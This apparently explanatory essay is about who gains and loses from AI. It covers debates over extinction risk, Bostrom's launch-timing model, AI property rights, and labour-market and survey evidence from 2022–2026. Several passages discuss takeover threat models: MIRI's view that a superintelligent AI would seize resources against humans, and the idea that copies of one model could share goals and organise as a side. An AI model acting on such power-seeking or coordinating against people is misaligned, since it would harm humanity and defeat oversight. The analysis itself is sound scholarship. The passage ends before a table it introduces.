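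Many critics questioned who was speaking for humanity. They said the people most worried about extinction were mainly highly educated white men from fairly affluent, secular backgrounds, who presented their own priorities as impartial. One critic quoted by Bristow and colleagues wrote that elites were "unlikely to experience harm from 'AI' unless everyone else on the planet does first". On this view, privileged people worry about extinction because it is the only harm from AI that would affect them.

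In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson argued that no group of experts, and especially not technologists alone, should decide which risks count and which values a safe AI should follow. An AI that always obeyed its owner might be safe in a narrow technical sense and still give that owner dangerous power over other people.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that organisations pursuing AGI use talk of safety and of benefiting humanity to avoid responsibility for systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. The acronym covers seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism and effective altruism, whose ideas Gebru and Torres trace to twentieth-century eugenics. Defenders of research on human extinction replied that the acronym lumps together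 different ideas, and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people trying to prevent it believe.

They also replied, more simply, that extinction would spare no class and that, if it was a real possibility, working only on present harms might be like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. Class did affect survival on the Titanic, where about 60 per cent of first-class passengers survived but only about 25 per cent of those in third class. Extinction would kill owners as well as workers, so owners would not gain from it at workers' expense, and it fails the test of opposed interests.

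People who face the same risk from AI can have different interests in taking it. An investor who might make a fortune from AI and a clerk who might lose a job to it would face the same chance of being killed, but the investor could gain far more. So they could agree on how dangerous AI is and still disagree about whether anyone should build it.

Bristow and colleagues regard the two camps as caricatures but find real differences between them. People worried about extinction think developers will eventually be able to build AI that nobody can control, while their critics consider this very unlikely in the foreseeable future. The first group mostly wants to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while the second gives priority to those who already bear the heaviest burdens. Both groups distrust the companies, want strong regulation and support many of the same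 proposals. The choice of "we" therefore affected what each group considered urgent more than which laws it wanted. The pause was an exception, since it would have done little for people already denied loans because of existing software.

### How three texts divide society

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) added a third camp, the accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible. It analysed one text from each camp: MIRI's *The Problem*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), and the research philosophy published in 2022 by Gebru's institute, DAIR. Its questions included who wins and who loses in each text.

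| Text | Who gains | Who loses | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Whoever controls superintelligence, briefly, and then the AI systems | All of humanity | An international halt or strict limits |
| Andreessen | Everyone, through the work of entrepreneurs | Everyone, if regulation slows growth | Free markets and little regulation |
| DAIR | Existing elites | Marginalised communities | Community control, including the right to refuse harmful systems |

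Only DAIR's text describes a lasting conflict between groups of people. Andreessen expects markets to benefit everybody, and calls them "how we take care of people we don't know". But his phrase separates "we", who provide the care, from the strangers who receive it. Markets provide for strangers who have money or something to sell. If AI could do nearly all paid work, many would have neither, unless someone gave them an income.

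MIRI's text forecasts extinction and contains little about how the gains from AI would be shared if humanity survived. DAIR's text addresses that question directly but offers no plan for preventing a disaster that would harm elites as well.

Oldenburg and Papyshev criticise all three camps for treating the future as fixed unless society adopts their preferred remedy, and recommend instead that governments judge AI by its observed effects and adjust the rules as they learn. This would work well for harms that occur repeatedly, such as biased hiring decisions, but not for human extinction, because regulators could not adjust the rules afterwards. Their study also covers only one text per camp, so it cannot show how typical these views are.

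### "We won't be fine"

The same difference appeared in the comments on *The Problem*, which MIRI posted in 2025 on LessWrong, a forum where many readers worry about extinction from AI. A commenter called Roko argued that MIRI had misunderstood how power works. Roko expected many AI systems, organised into competing firms. A firm that tried to seize the world would have to fight all the others, as well as the governments that protect property. Roko also argued that theft and violence are so wasteful that an AI economy growing out of the present one would keep property rights.

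A pessimist replied that AI firms could take everything from people without breaking the law, by using manipulative advertising, small print and lobbying. The pessimist gave the example of enclosure in England, which made villagers poor even though the economy did well.

An optimist objected that England went on to lead the industrial revolution, which brought large and lasting gains to every class. The optimist accepted that enclosure increased inequality and made many people worse off, especially at first. The pessimist answered that most of the people who lost their land stayed poor until they died. Life did improve later for other people, but this did not contradict the pessimist, who had claimed only that "we won't be fine".

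The optimist and the pessimist agreed on most of the facts, but the optimist judged enclosure by what happened to English people over several generations, while the pessimist judged it by what happened to those alive at the time. A villager who lost the use of common land at 30 in 1800 would have been 70 in 1840, and historians still disagree about how much real wages had risen by then. Both could therefore be right about England, and also about AI if it ruined most people now living and enriched their grandchildren.

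The pessimist at first spoke of AI dispossessing all ordinary humans, but later corrected this to "most". Someone pointed out that the argument had shifted far from a war between people and machines, to human elites using AI against everyone else. By then, the pessimist's "we" referred to something close to the permanent underclass that people in Silicon Valley were warning about.

The optimist also argued that capitalist reforms usually create more winners than losers. The pessimist replied that a trillion AI systems and a handful of people could be the winners while most humans lost. Whether that outcome would be a success depends on whether AI systems should be counted, and counting winners and losers assumes an answer to that question.

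Their choice of "we" affects the policy they would accept. Someone who counts all later generations could support enclosure even if nobody compensated the villagers, but someone who counts only the living would want the gainers to pay them. Compensation could have satisfied both if the gains from higher crop yields were large enough to fund it. But the pessimist doubted that markets would ever produce such payments, and thought someone would have to impose concern for human welfare on AI by fiat. Roko instead wanted AI spread widely through the economy and strict limits on government.

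### The old, the young and people not yet born

If "we" means only people now alive, that can also be a reason to develop AI faster. Matthew Barnett, who writes on LessWrong about the economics of AI, says he feels much more loyalty to existing people than to the human species and all its possible descendants. If AI arrived sooner, it could speed up medical research and save old people who would otherwise die. Barnett accepts that this has to be weighed against safety.

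Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates when launching superintelligence would raise the average person's life expectancy. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. With superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below 97 per cent. If the technology added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

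Waiting may make AI safer, but people die in the meantime. In Bostrom's simplest model of this trade-off, the best time to wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of extinction from launching today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The annual chance of dying from other causes is m₀ before the launch and m₁ after it. If the formula gives a negative number, waiting is not worth it. The table shows the results for people of different ages, assuming safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

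| Years left to live without AI | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% | Risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 4 months | 48% |
| 40 | 8 months | 9 years | 19% |
| 60 | 4 years | 13 years | 13% |

Someone with ten years left to live would accept a nearly 50% risk of death for the prospect of centuries of life, while a young person has time to wait for better odds. Old and young people could therefore want advanced AI launched at different times even if they have the same beliefs about it.

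The model probably exaggerates the case for hurrying, because it gives everyone a constant chance of dying, which averages 2.5 per cent a year. Bostrom himself notes that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8 per cent of the world's population. About a third as many people would therefore die in the first years of waiting as the model implies.

The assumed death rate can reverse the decision. Suppose that a year's delay cuts the risk of extinction from 20 to 18 per cent. Among 8 billion people, this saves 160 million lives on average. In the model, 200 million people die during the year, and launching at once would have saved 80 per cent of them, or 160 million, so the delay loses as many lives as it saves. At the actual death rate, it loses only about 50 million and is clearly worthwhile. Most of the people who would die waiting are old or ill, so their interests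 still conflict with those of the young.

Averages also don't show who bears the loss. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk can be read as the share of the population that AI would be expected to kill. If 100 people had 40 years left each, they would have 4,000 years in all. An AI that killed 97 of them and gave the other three 1,400 years each would raise the total to 4,200. This resembles a gain under the Kaldor–Hicks test, with years of life in place of money, but it fails that test because the survivors could not compensate the dead. Bostrom offers the calculation only as a first step. In later versions, extra years matter less to someone who already has many, which leads to somewhat longer waits.

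Bostrom concludes that the poor, like the old and the sick, should generally want superintelligence earlier than comfortable people do, because they have less to lose and more to gain. If he is right, the usual picture of rich enthusiasts and reluctant workers is backwards. The critics of the pause letter also gave priority to the worst off, but wanted society to deal with the harm AI was already doing to them.

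Bostrom's conclusion depends on the poor receiving the treatment, and he sets aside the unequal sharing of benefits between countries and individuals. If someone with 40 years left has only a one in a hundred chance of getting the treatment, and will otherwise live no longer than before, the highest risk worth taking falls from 97 to 25 per cent. Someone with no chance of getting it should not accept any risk. A promise to provide the treatment afterwards might not help, because it faces the same commitment problem as a promise of basic income to workers.

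Some people think that anyone who has reached about 70 has had a full life, which would be a reason to favour the young and wait. Bostrom replies that old age seems bad mainly because of illness and loss, which the technology might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

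People also care about relatives of other ages. A grandmother may want to wait for the sake of her grandchildren, who may want to hurry for her sake. Bostrom thinks these concerns roughly cancel out. A critic of the version posted on LessWrong, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objected that ordinary people want their children to be happy and the world to continue, so the model misrepresents even the people it counts. The reply was that the model is meant to cover only one part of ethics. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, says he is 58 and fears AI will kill him before he reaches 65. He finds the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

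Counting people who have not been born changes the answer far more than any of this. If only the 8 billion people alive count, a year's delay that leads to 62 million deaths is worthwhile when it reduces the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. If 800 billion people who might live later count equally, a reduction of less than 0.01 points is enough. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called reducing such risks the principal moral priority from an impersonal perspective, which includes possible future people. He also recognised that a view concerned only with present people favours speed, according to *Superintelligence 27*, part of a reading group's summary of the book.

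The same philosopher has given reasons for both caution and haste by drawing the boundary of "we" in different places. In 2026 he suggested moving quickly towards AGI and then being ready to pause briefly before full deployment, when researchers could test the actual system, though he did not recommend a particular policy.

The unborn and the dying have little influence over when advanced AI is launched. Future people cannot vote or strike, and the very ill may not live until the next election. Bostrom worries that if healthy middle-aged people always control the decision, each new group of them will have its own reasons to wait, and the launch may never come. But company founders who hope to profit in their own lifetimes have an incentive to launch sooner.

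### The nation

Governments usually take "we" to mean their own country. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe a 2025 American executive order that presented AI as a race for global leadership and treated regulation as a possible obstacle. Russia wanted to avoid depending on Western platforms, China tied AI to economic modernisation and social stability, and Brazil emphasised industrial competitiveness. In such strategies, a foreign country's progress can count as a loss even if it produces medicines that everyone could use.

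A national "we" can also hide losses at home. Britain led the world in cotton manufacturing while its handloom weavers became poor, and a country could win a race to superintelligence while most of its workers lost their wages. But national governments can at least tax the winners, and no such authority exists for humanity as a whole. A promise to benefit everyone may therefore be worth less to a displaced worker than a modest national programme that pays out every month.

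Who counts as "we" affects how fast countries develop AI. If American and Chinese developers were level, neither could safely pause alone, because the other would overtake it. Bostrom suggests that both countries could suspend large training runs for a limited period, perhaps with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle. Each would be acting in its own national interest, and the two would need to agree only that an accident could harm them both.

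### People and AI systems

MIRI puts humans on one side and superintelligent AI on the other. It argues that such an AI would come into conflict with people because it could pursue any goal better with more resources and without human interference. In this view, the difference between owners and workers is minor compared with their shared interest in staying alive.

Others would include AI systems in "we". Barnett expects some AI systems to become full participants in society, with their own goals and social structures. He was replying to Laine's fear of a rich but static society in which nobody could rise by talent. Barnett argued that such a society would look static only to someone who ignored the AI systems. He added that people might join them by upgrading their own minds, and that those who did not would live rather like pensioners.

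In another comment, Barnett considered which coalition a self-interested person should join. He saw more practical reason to include future AI systems than distant human descendants, if the coalition was going to include beings who do not yet exist, because the AI systems would be more powerful. He added that he does not base his own morality on such calculations.

In episode 48 of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI risk, Guive Assadi proposes giving AI systems property rights. They would then come to rely on the legal system that protects human property, and would not kill or rob people because doing so would undermine that system. The episode also considers whether AI systems would fear being the next victims, since a model that expected a newer one to make it obsolete might want laws that protect the obsolete, including humans.

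Pensioners offer some support for this view, since they keep their savings even though employers no longer need them. But younger people expect to grow old themselves, and many have elderly parents, which gives them reasons to protect pensioners that AI systems would lack. The law has also denied property rights to some groups before, including enslaved people and, in many countries, married women.

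The LessWrong writer cousin_it argues that people avoid stealing mostly because their own society enforces the rule, and that they often mistreat weaker outsiders, such as farmed animals and less powerful countries. Humans would be weaker outsiders to AI systems, so an AI that copied human morality perfectly might treat people as people treat animals. How people were treated would then depend on whether the AI systems included them in their own "we".

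It is also uncertain whether AI systems would form a side. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that they would not naturally unite against people. Clever people could band together against everyone else, but they do not see themselves as a group with common interests, and AI systems built by rival companies might not either. But copies of the same model could share goals, which would make it much easier for them to organise than it was for the weavers. They might have class awareness and organisation from the start.

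Policy recommendations differ more across this boundary than across any other. Those who see AI systems as future members of society want contracts, property and legal protection for them, while MIRI wants governments to stop anyone from building them. Assadi and MIRI both want people to survive, but they disagree mainly about whether a powerful AI would keep to rules that also protect people. That is a factual question, and defining "we" differently would not settle it.

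Drawing the line between people and machines also leaves disputes among people unresolved. Most people might support a law requiring humans to stay in charge of AI, but control by a parliament, a company's board or a dictator would satisfy it. Workers and capital owners could unite to prevent a machine takeover and still disagree about which of them should control the machines.

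## Which groups have gained and lost so far, 2022–2026

Most claims about AI and class are forecasts, but economists now have almost four years of data since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. AI has not caused mass unemployment so far. The clearest losers are call-centre workers and young people looking for office jobs, and the clearest gainers are shareholders. Economists still dispute how much AI contributed to these gains and losses.

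### What an exposure score measures

Payroll records do not show whether a worker lost a job to AI, so researchers usually compare occupations by exposure, or how much of their work AI can do. Many start from O*NET, a public American database of the tasks and abilities each occupation requires. A person or a language model then labels the tasks AI could do. If AI could do six of a bookkeeper's ten tasks and one of a roofer's ten, a simple score would be 0.6 for bookkeepers and 0.1 for roofers. If the number of bookkeepers then falls relative to the number of roofers, AI is one possible reason.

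A high score can mean replacement or higher pay. If AI makes bookkeepers faster, firms will need fewer of them unless lower prices attract many new clients. Pay depends on which tasks are left. The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson argued in 2025 that when a machine takes over the easy tasks, fewer people are qualified for the rest, so pay can rise even as jobs disappear. When it takes over the expert tasks, more people can do the rest, so pay may fall.

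The scores also vary by rater. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* gave three leading AI models the same tasks and instructions, and average exposure was 3.6 times as high with one model as with another. The estimated effect in exposed counties was negative and significant with one set of ratings but positive and insignificant with another. IZA World of Labor describes a version with four models, in which the share of occupations rated highly exposed ranged from 14 to 51 per cent depending on the model.

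*AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), a preprint on the American Political Science Association's website, found that forecasts differ widely on which occupations and industries are vulnerable, and suggests this may be why public opinion on AI is unsettled. The forecasts disagree partly because they measure different technologies. According to *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), older measures of automation identified low-paid routine jobs as exposed, while newer ones identify well-paid analytical and managerial work.

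Other researchers measure what people actually use AI for. Anthropic publishes an index of the tasks people bring to its AI model, Claude. Economists at the St. Louis Federal Reserve surveyed nearly 14,000 workers and found that exposure scores explained only about half of the variation in AI use between occupations. Based on the score for medical secretaries, 61 per cent of them would be expected to use AI, but only 16.8 per cent did, because of privacy rules and the consequences of mistakes.

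### Why AI could narrow wage gaps and widen wealth gaps

Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025), in *AI Adoption and Inequality*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, combined AI exposure scores with British survey data on what 28,588 employees earned and owned between 2016 and 2020. They counted as exposed the highest-scoring occupations that together made up 30 per cent of hours worked. About 60 per cent of workers near the top of the income distribution had an exposed job, compared with 15 per cent near the bottom. But nearly half of the lowest-paid workers were exposed to earlier automation of routine work, compared with fewer than a fifth of the highest-paid.

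High earners also own the most wealth and keep more of it in shares. To weigh these facts against each other, Rockall and colleagues used a task-based model, in which every occupation consists of many tasks and a new technology increases the share that machines can do. The wage in an occupation is

w = (1 − α) × ηY/l

Here α is the share of tasks that machines do, Y is the economy's output, η is the occupation's share of that output and l is the number of people in the occupation. Suppose AI raises α from 40 to 50 per cent for lawyers and leaves it unchanged for cleaners, while output grows by 10.6 per cent. Lawyers' wages fall by about 8 per cent, because they do a sixth fewer tasks and the growth in output only partly offsets this. Cleaners' wages rise by 10.6 per cent, in line with output.

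The lawyers may still gain overall. Firms need more capital to run the new technology, and savings in the model never rise enough to fully meet that demand, so the return on capital stays higher. A lawyer with a large portfolio can gain more from this than they lose in wages, but a cleaner without savings gains nothing from it. The table shows the model's predictions. Changes in the Gini index are in percentage points, so a rise from 0.40 to 0.42 is 2 points.

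| Scenario | Wage inequality | Wealth inequality | Output | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine automation, 1980–2014 | +2.05 | +6.89 | +9.6% | +0.2% |
| AI only replaces tasks | −1.73 | +7.18 | +10.6% | +0.2% |
| AI also makes some workers more valuable | −0.22 | +7.16 | +10.6% | +0.2% |
| AI only replaces tasks, and firms choose how much to adopt | −3.91 | +13.67 | +20.7% | −0.5% |

Wage gaps barely narrow in the third row, because the jobs that AI can assist rather than replace are mostly well paid. In the last row, firms adopt far more AI because replacing a highly paid worker saves more than replacing a low-paid one. Wealth inequality rises in every scenario, and average wages hardly change because most of the extra output goes to owners. When the model includes firms' decisions about adopting AI, a 15 per cent tax on capital would lower wealth inequality by 3.7 points but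 reduce output by 26.9 per cent, since firms would use less AI and less of other capital.

These are forecasts for 2014 to 2048. In the first two AI scenarios, Rockall and colleagues assume that AI will increase capital's share of income by as much as earlier automation did. In the model, nobody can change occupation or become unemployed, and AI creates no new kinds of work. The wage prediction therefore depends much more on the assumptions than the wealth prediction does, which holds in all their scenarios.

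### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known measurements come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study first released in August 2025 and updated a year later. It uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 4 per cent.

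Among people aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the others. The same gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

This gap arose because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed them. The rate at which young people left exposed jobs fell. The decline was also concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to do a task for them rather than to help them do it. This is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because a general slump in office hiring would not obviously be concentrated in the same occupations.

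The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and technology firms that had overhired in the pandemic were cutting back. Leaving out computer occupations barely changed the result, and leaving out technology firms changed it only a little. Brynjolfsson and colleagues then compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, allowing for several rival explanations.

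| What the comparison allows for | Gap for workers aged 22–25, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
| Remote work | −15 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 |
| All three | −8 (not statistically significant) |

Interest rates look like a poor explanation. Higher rates hit construction hard, and construction workers are among the least exposed to AI. But the measure of sensitivity to interest rates comes from before 2020 and may miss some effects on office work.

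Education is harder to rule out. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared, which would hurt hiring in graduate jobs regardless of AI. But AI may be good at what a degree teaches, such as applying written rules and standard methods. If so, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The true figure could lie anywhere between the two estimates, or outside them if something else is responsible.

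Some critics argue that the decline began before ChatGPT. Young people's employment in exposed jobs did boom early in the pandemic and then fall back. But according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the gap rose by 13 points to its peak in 2020 and has since fallen by 30, so the end of the boom could explain less than half of the fall.

The most serious doubt is whether ADP's clients represent employers nationwide. Between 2022 and 2024, the employment gap for young workers was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in a large national survey, too small to distinguish from zero. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, the payroll researchers' own summary, attributes part of the difference to revisions to the survey's population figures. It also acknowledges that comparisons within individual firms have become more sensitive to the method used.

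Two studies from public institutions found worse job outcomes for young people in fields exposed to AI. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations, especially among the young, because people were taking longer to find work, not because more were losing their jobs. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that employment among new graduates with the most exposed degrees was initially 5 percentage points lower, and earnings 13 per cent lower, partly because graduates took jobs in lower-paying industries.

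*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers or other groups. It did find some sign of a link with remote work. The result does not contradict the Census paper, since a graduate who gives up on programming and works in a shop still counts as employed. The study also used a monthly survey with few people in each age group and occupation, which makes moderate effects hard to detect. Taken together, the evidence makes it likely that young people in exposed jobs have lost out, but the size of the loss is very uncertain.

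### Experienced professionals and freelancers

In the payroll data, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can supply knowledge that someone has written down, but not what people learn from practice, such as how to calm an angry client. A 45-year-old lawyer who has both kinds of knowledge can use AI for the written kind and charge clients for what she has learned from practice.

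Experience may be only part of the explanation. American firms have hired and fired little since 2022, which protects people who already have jobs, whether or not AI makes them more useful. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite suggestive evidence from California of more layoffs among workers with degrees whose jobs are exposed to AI.

Freelancers are a useful comparison with employees because clients can stop using them without dismissing anyone. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, describes research showing that freelancers in work exposed to AI lost jobs and earnings after text and image generators appeared. A strong record did not protect them, and some of the best lost the most. So secure contracts may protect some senior employees more than their skill does.

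### Call-centre workers

In October 2026, Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* put the number of call-centre workers worldwide 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Employment had fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after no such falls in the earlier quarters since 2009. The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment had grown in step with other office work until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or shrank while other office jobs kept growing.

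Only 10.8 per cent of those who changed jobs in middle-income countries moved into technical support, software or similar work, where median pay was 7 to 13 per cent higher. Half moved to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

AI at first seemed likely to help these workers. In a study of 5,172 customer-support agents, which Marciniak also describes, those with an AI assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour, and beginners improved most. But if beginners are more productive, a firm needs fewer of them to answer the same number of calls.

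The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that contact centres and related business services in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in 2025, reaching 1.68 million. This does not necessarily contradict Revelio's figures, because the count includes much more than call centres, and employment can grow in one country while the world total falls. AI might even move more call-centre work to the Philippines. Fortune (2026) cites research in which automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5 per cent, and one economist suggests that AI is now making labour easier to trade in the same way.

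Moving calls between countries cannot by itself explain a worldwide fall, but other cost-cutting could, such as self-service websites. According to The Straits Times, US bills to discourage companies from sending calls abroad may also be delaying new hiring in the Philippines. AI is the most plausible explanation for the timing, but nobody has separated its effect from the effects of these other factors.

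### Manual and low-paid workers

AI has so far had little effect on manual workers. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study by the investment firm Apollo, found no effect on blue-collar pay. Young people's employment grew in occupations less exposed to AI, many of them manual, but it might have grown without AI. Graduates who cannot find office work could eventually compete for some of these jobs and hold down pay.

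The Apollo study, by Edlich and Slok, found slower wage growth in the jobs most exposed to AI, especially among low-paid workers, but no detectable change in employment. It used Claude records and wage data for 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. After 2023, real wage growth was 6.7 percentage points lower in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed. For the lowest-paid quarter the gap was 10.7 points, while the highest-paid quarter had no significant loss. The study estimates the total loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

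If they are right, AI has so far widened wage gaps, the opposite of the main IMF forecast. However, Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *The betrayal behind the data-center backlash* that only 11 of the 321 occupations counted as highly exposed, so anything else that held back pay in a few of those 11 could look like an effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in basic pay between more and less exposed jobs. Their figures leave out overtime, tips and bonuses, which may explain some of the disagreement.

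### Shareholders and AI staff

Share prices have moved far more than wages. American household wealth rose by about $21 trillion between early 2024 and early 2026, according to Morgan Stanley research that Lichtenberg summarises, and directly held shares accounted for half the increase. The top fifth of earners own 87 per cent of directly held shares and mutual funds, and households over 55 own 79 per cent.

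The top fifth hold $49.8 trillion in shares, six times what they earn from work in a year. A 1 per cent fall in their earnings would cost them $83 billion, while a 1 per cent rise in share prices would add about $500 billion to their wealth. The bottom 40 per cent hold $1.7 trillion in shares and earn $1.8 trillion a year from work, so the same two changes would roughly cancel out. Many professionals whose jobs are highly exposed to AI are in the top fifth. Median pay in high-exposure occupations is $97,000, more than double that in low-exposure ones.

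The increase in wealth has been measured, but attributing it to AI is partly a guess. According to Morgan Stanley, corporate profits jumped in the second quarter of 2026 mainly because firms raised prices while their costs barely changed, not because AI had made them more productive. Share prices also reflect investors' hopes for future profits. Investment by American telecommunications companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell to $49 billion by 2002 as several of the largest went bankrupt. Many of the people who had paid for the internet's cables lost their money, even though the internet kept growing.

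It is unclear how much the staff of AI companies have gained from owning shares in their employers. Morgan Stanley's data do not separate them from other shareholders, and the payroll study covers only base salary.

### Owners in one country, workers in another

According to Marciniak, investment in AI is increasingly concentrated in a few companies and countries, which also control much of the supply of chips and cloud computing. Outsourced office work is done elsewhere, mainly in India and the Philippines. CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026) reports that automation is starting to replace tasks that millions of people there once handled. If an American company replaces a call centre in Manila with software, its shareholders receive the savings and the Philippines loses the wages.

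Data from several countries suggest that AI has displaced workers only on a small scale. The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, concluded in a June 2026 review that large-scale displacement remained limited, according to the Straits Times. The Philippine outsourcing industry still employs 1.9 million people, although its best-case employment target for 2028 has dropped from 2.5 million to 2.14 million. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research reports that researchers have found weaker hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI in both Britain and the United States.

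Poorer countries have fewer jobs exposed to AI. But another ILO paper, cited by Revelio Labs, found that the jobs most at risk there are often the entry-level office posts that have given women and young people a way into steady work. Losing even a small number of these posts can therefore matter a great deal to the people who would have had them.

### Whether the losers share an economic position

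Nearly all the people who have lost so far work for a living, which places them in one class by Marx's definition. Their older colleagues, whose employment has grown, belong to the same class. The sharpest division in the labour data is between workers who already have experience and a job and those who have neither.

Weber's definition fits somewhat better, because many of the losers sell similar work. New programmers, call-centre agents and some freelancers do tasks that clients can describe in writing and check quickly, which makes the tasks easier to hand to AI. Otherwise these workers have little in common, and they don't share an employer, union or government. A computer science graduate in California may have parents whose shares have gained more than the graduate has lost in salary, while a call-centre worker in Manila may support a whole family.

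The gainers are more alike than the losers. They tend to be older, educated and well paid, and they own shares in the same few companies, including through funds they didn't choose with AI in mind. Some also work in jobs exposed to AI, so they could lose their salaries and still gain overall.

Whether young workers stay behind depends partly on whether they can still get the experience that seems to protect older workers. Someone who starts a career two years late may catch up by 35. But if firms stop training beginners, experienced workers will become scarce, and the few young people who were trained could earn more, unless AI can do their work too.

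## Whether people exposed to AI think and vote as a group, 2023–2026

Surveys and experiments since 2023 suggest that the people who have lost from AI so far do not see themselves as a group, though they could still come to do so, as English working people did by 1832 in Thompson's account. British workers who expect to lose from AI want about as much redistribution as those who expect to gain, and Americans' views of AI vary more with their party than with their income.

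### Who expects to gain or lose

Green, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations*, asked a representative sample of British workers what they thought AI would do to their own jobs. Of these workers, 24 per cent expected to be losers and 10 per cent winners. The other two-thirds did not place themselves in either group.

These expectations only partly matched the exposure scores that experts give to occupations. They also varied with education, gender, age and employment sector. Two accountants with the same score might therefore expect opposite things from AI, even though a researcher who knew only their occupation would group them together.

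Green and colleagues found that the expected losers from AI and the expected winners supported redistribution to a similar degree. If the expected losers thought of AI as a class conflict, they should want more redistribution than the expected winners. The two groups did disagree about spending on education and training, and about immigration, which had also been a central issue for the parties that gained votes from workers exposed to robots.

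Many people seem to expect AI to take other people's jobs but not their own. In April 2026, the pollster Opinium surveyed the public, workers, students and employers for King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026). The college's summary, *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds*, reports that 57 per cent of the public expected widespread unemployment. But 55 per cent of workers were not worried about AI replacing them, according to Compare the Cloud's *UK public fears AI will mostly benefit investors and large companies*. Graduates were more anxious than other workers, with 45 per cent concerned about their own jobs.

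Forty-eight per cent of employers thought AI would create at least as many jobs as it destroyed, compared with 17 per cent of the public. This is the closest these surveys come to a division between classes. The public also expected investors and large companies to receive most of the benefits, so many people have some idea of who the opposing class would be. But 64 per cent of employers were worried about the economic effects of job losses, close to the 69 per cent of workers who were.

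People who use AI tend to view it more favourably. The University of Exeter's *Research shows stark social divides in AI use in the workplace* reports that people who often use generative AI are more likely to see it as an opportunity than as a threat to their job, while older people and those who don't use it are more likely to see a threat. *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security*, also from Exeter, reports a similar pattern in a survey of more than 11,000 adults in eight European countries. Experience with AI may reassure people, or optimistic people may be more willing to try it. Some of the people whose work AI can do best are also among its keenest users, so they are unlikely to join a movement against it.

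### Why an exposed professional may oppose redistribution

Lall (2026), in *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, found that western Europeans in occupations more exposed to AI were less likely to support redistribution and left-wing parties. They were more likely to support the mainstream right, but less likely to support the populist right, which increasingly favours generous welfare spending. Workers exposed to robots had moved in nearly the opposite direction.

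Lall's explanation is that highly exposed workers tend to expect AI to make them more productive. If they think it will raise their pay more than their risk of unemployment, they have more to lose from taxes and little extra need for a safety net.

Part of the evidence is observational, comparing people in different occupations. This alone cannot show that AI shaped anyone's politics, because lawyers and managers had reasons to dislike high taxes before ChatGPT. Lall also used an original experiment. Experiments can avoid this problem by assigning people to groups at random, so that the groups start out similar in pay and education.

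A calculation shows how much risk a well-paid worker might accept before wanting redistribution. Suppose a government takes 10 per cent of every income and shares the money equally. If the average income is £40,000, everyone receives £4,000. A solicitor who earns £70,000 pays £7,000, so she loses £3,000 overall. If AI replaced her and she had to take a job at £20,000, she would pay £2,000 and gain £2,000 overall. The table shows how likely that fall in income would have to be before the tax was in her interest. The last column assumes that an extra pound matters twice as much to someone with half the income.

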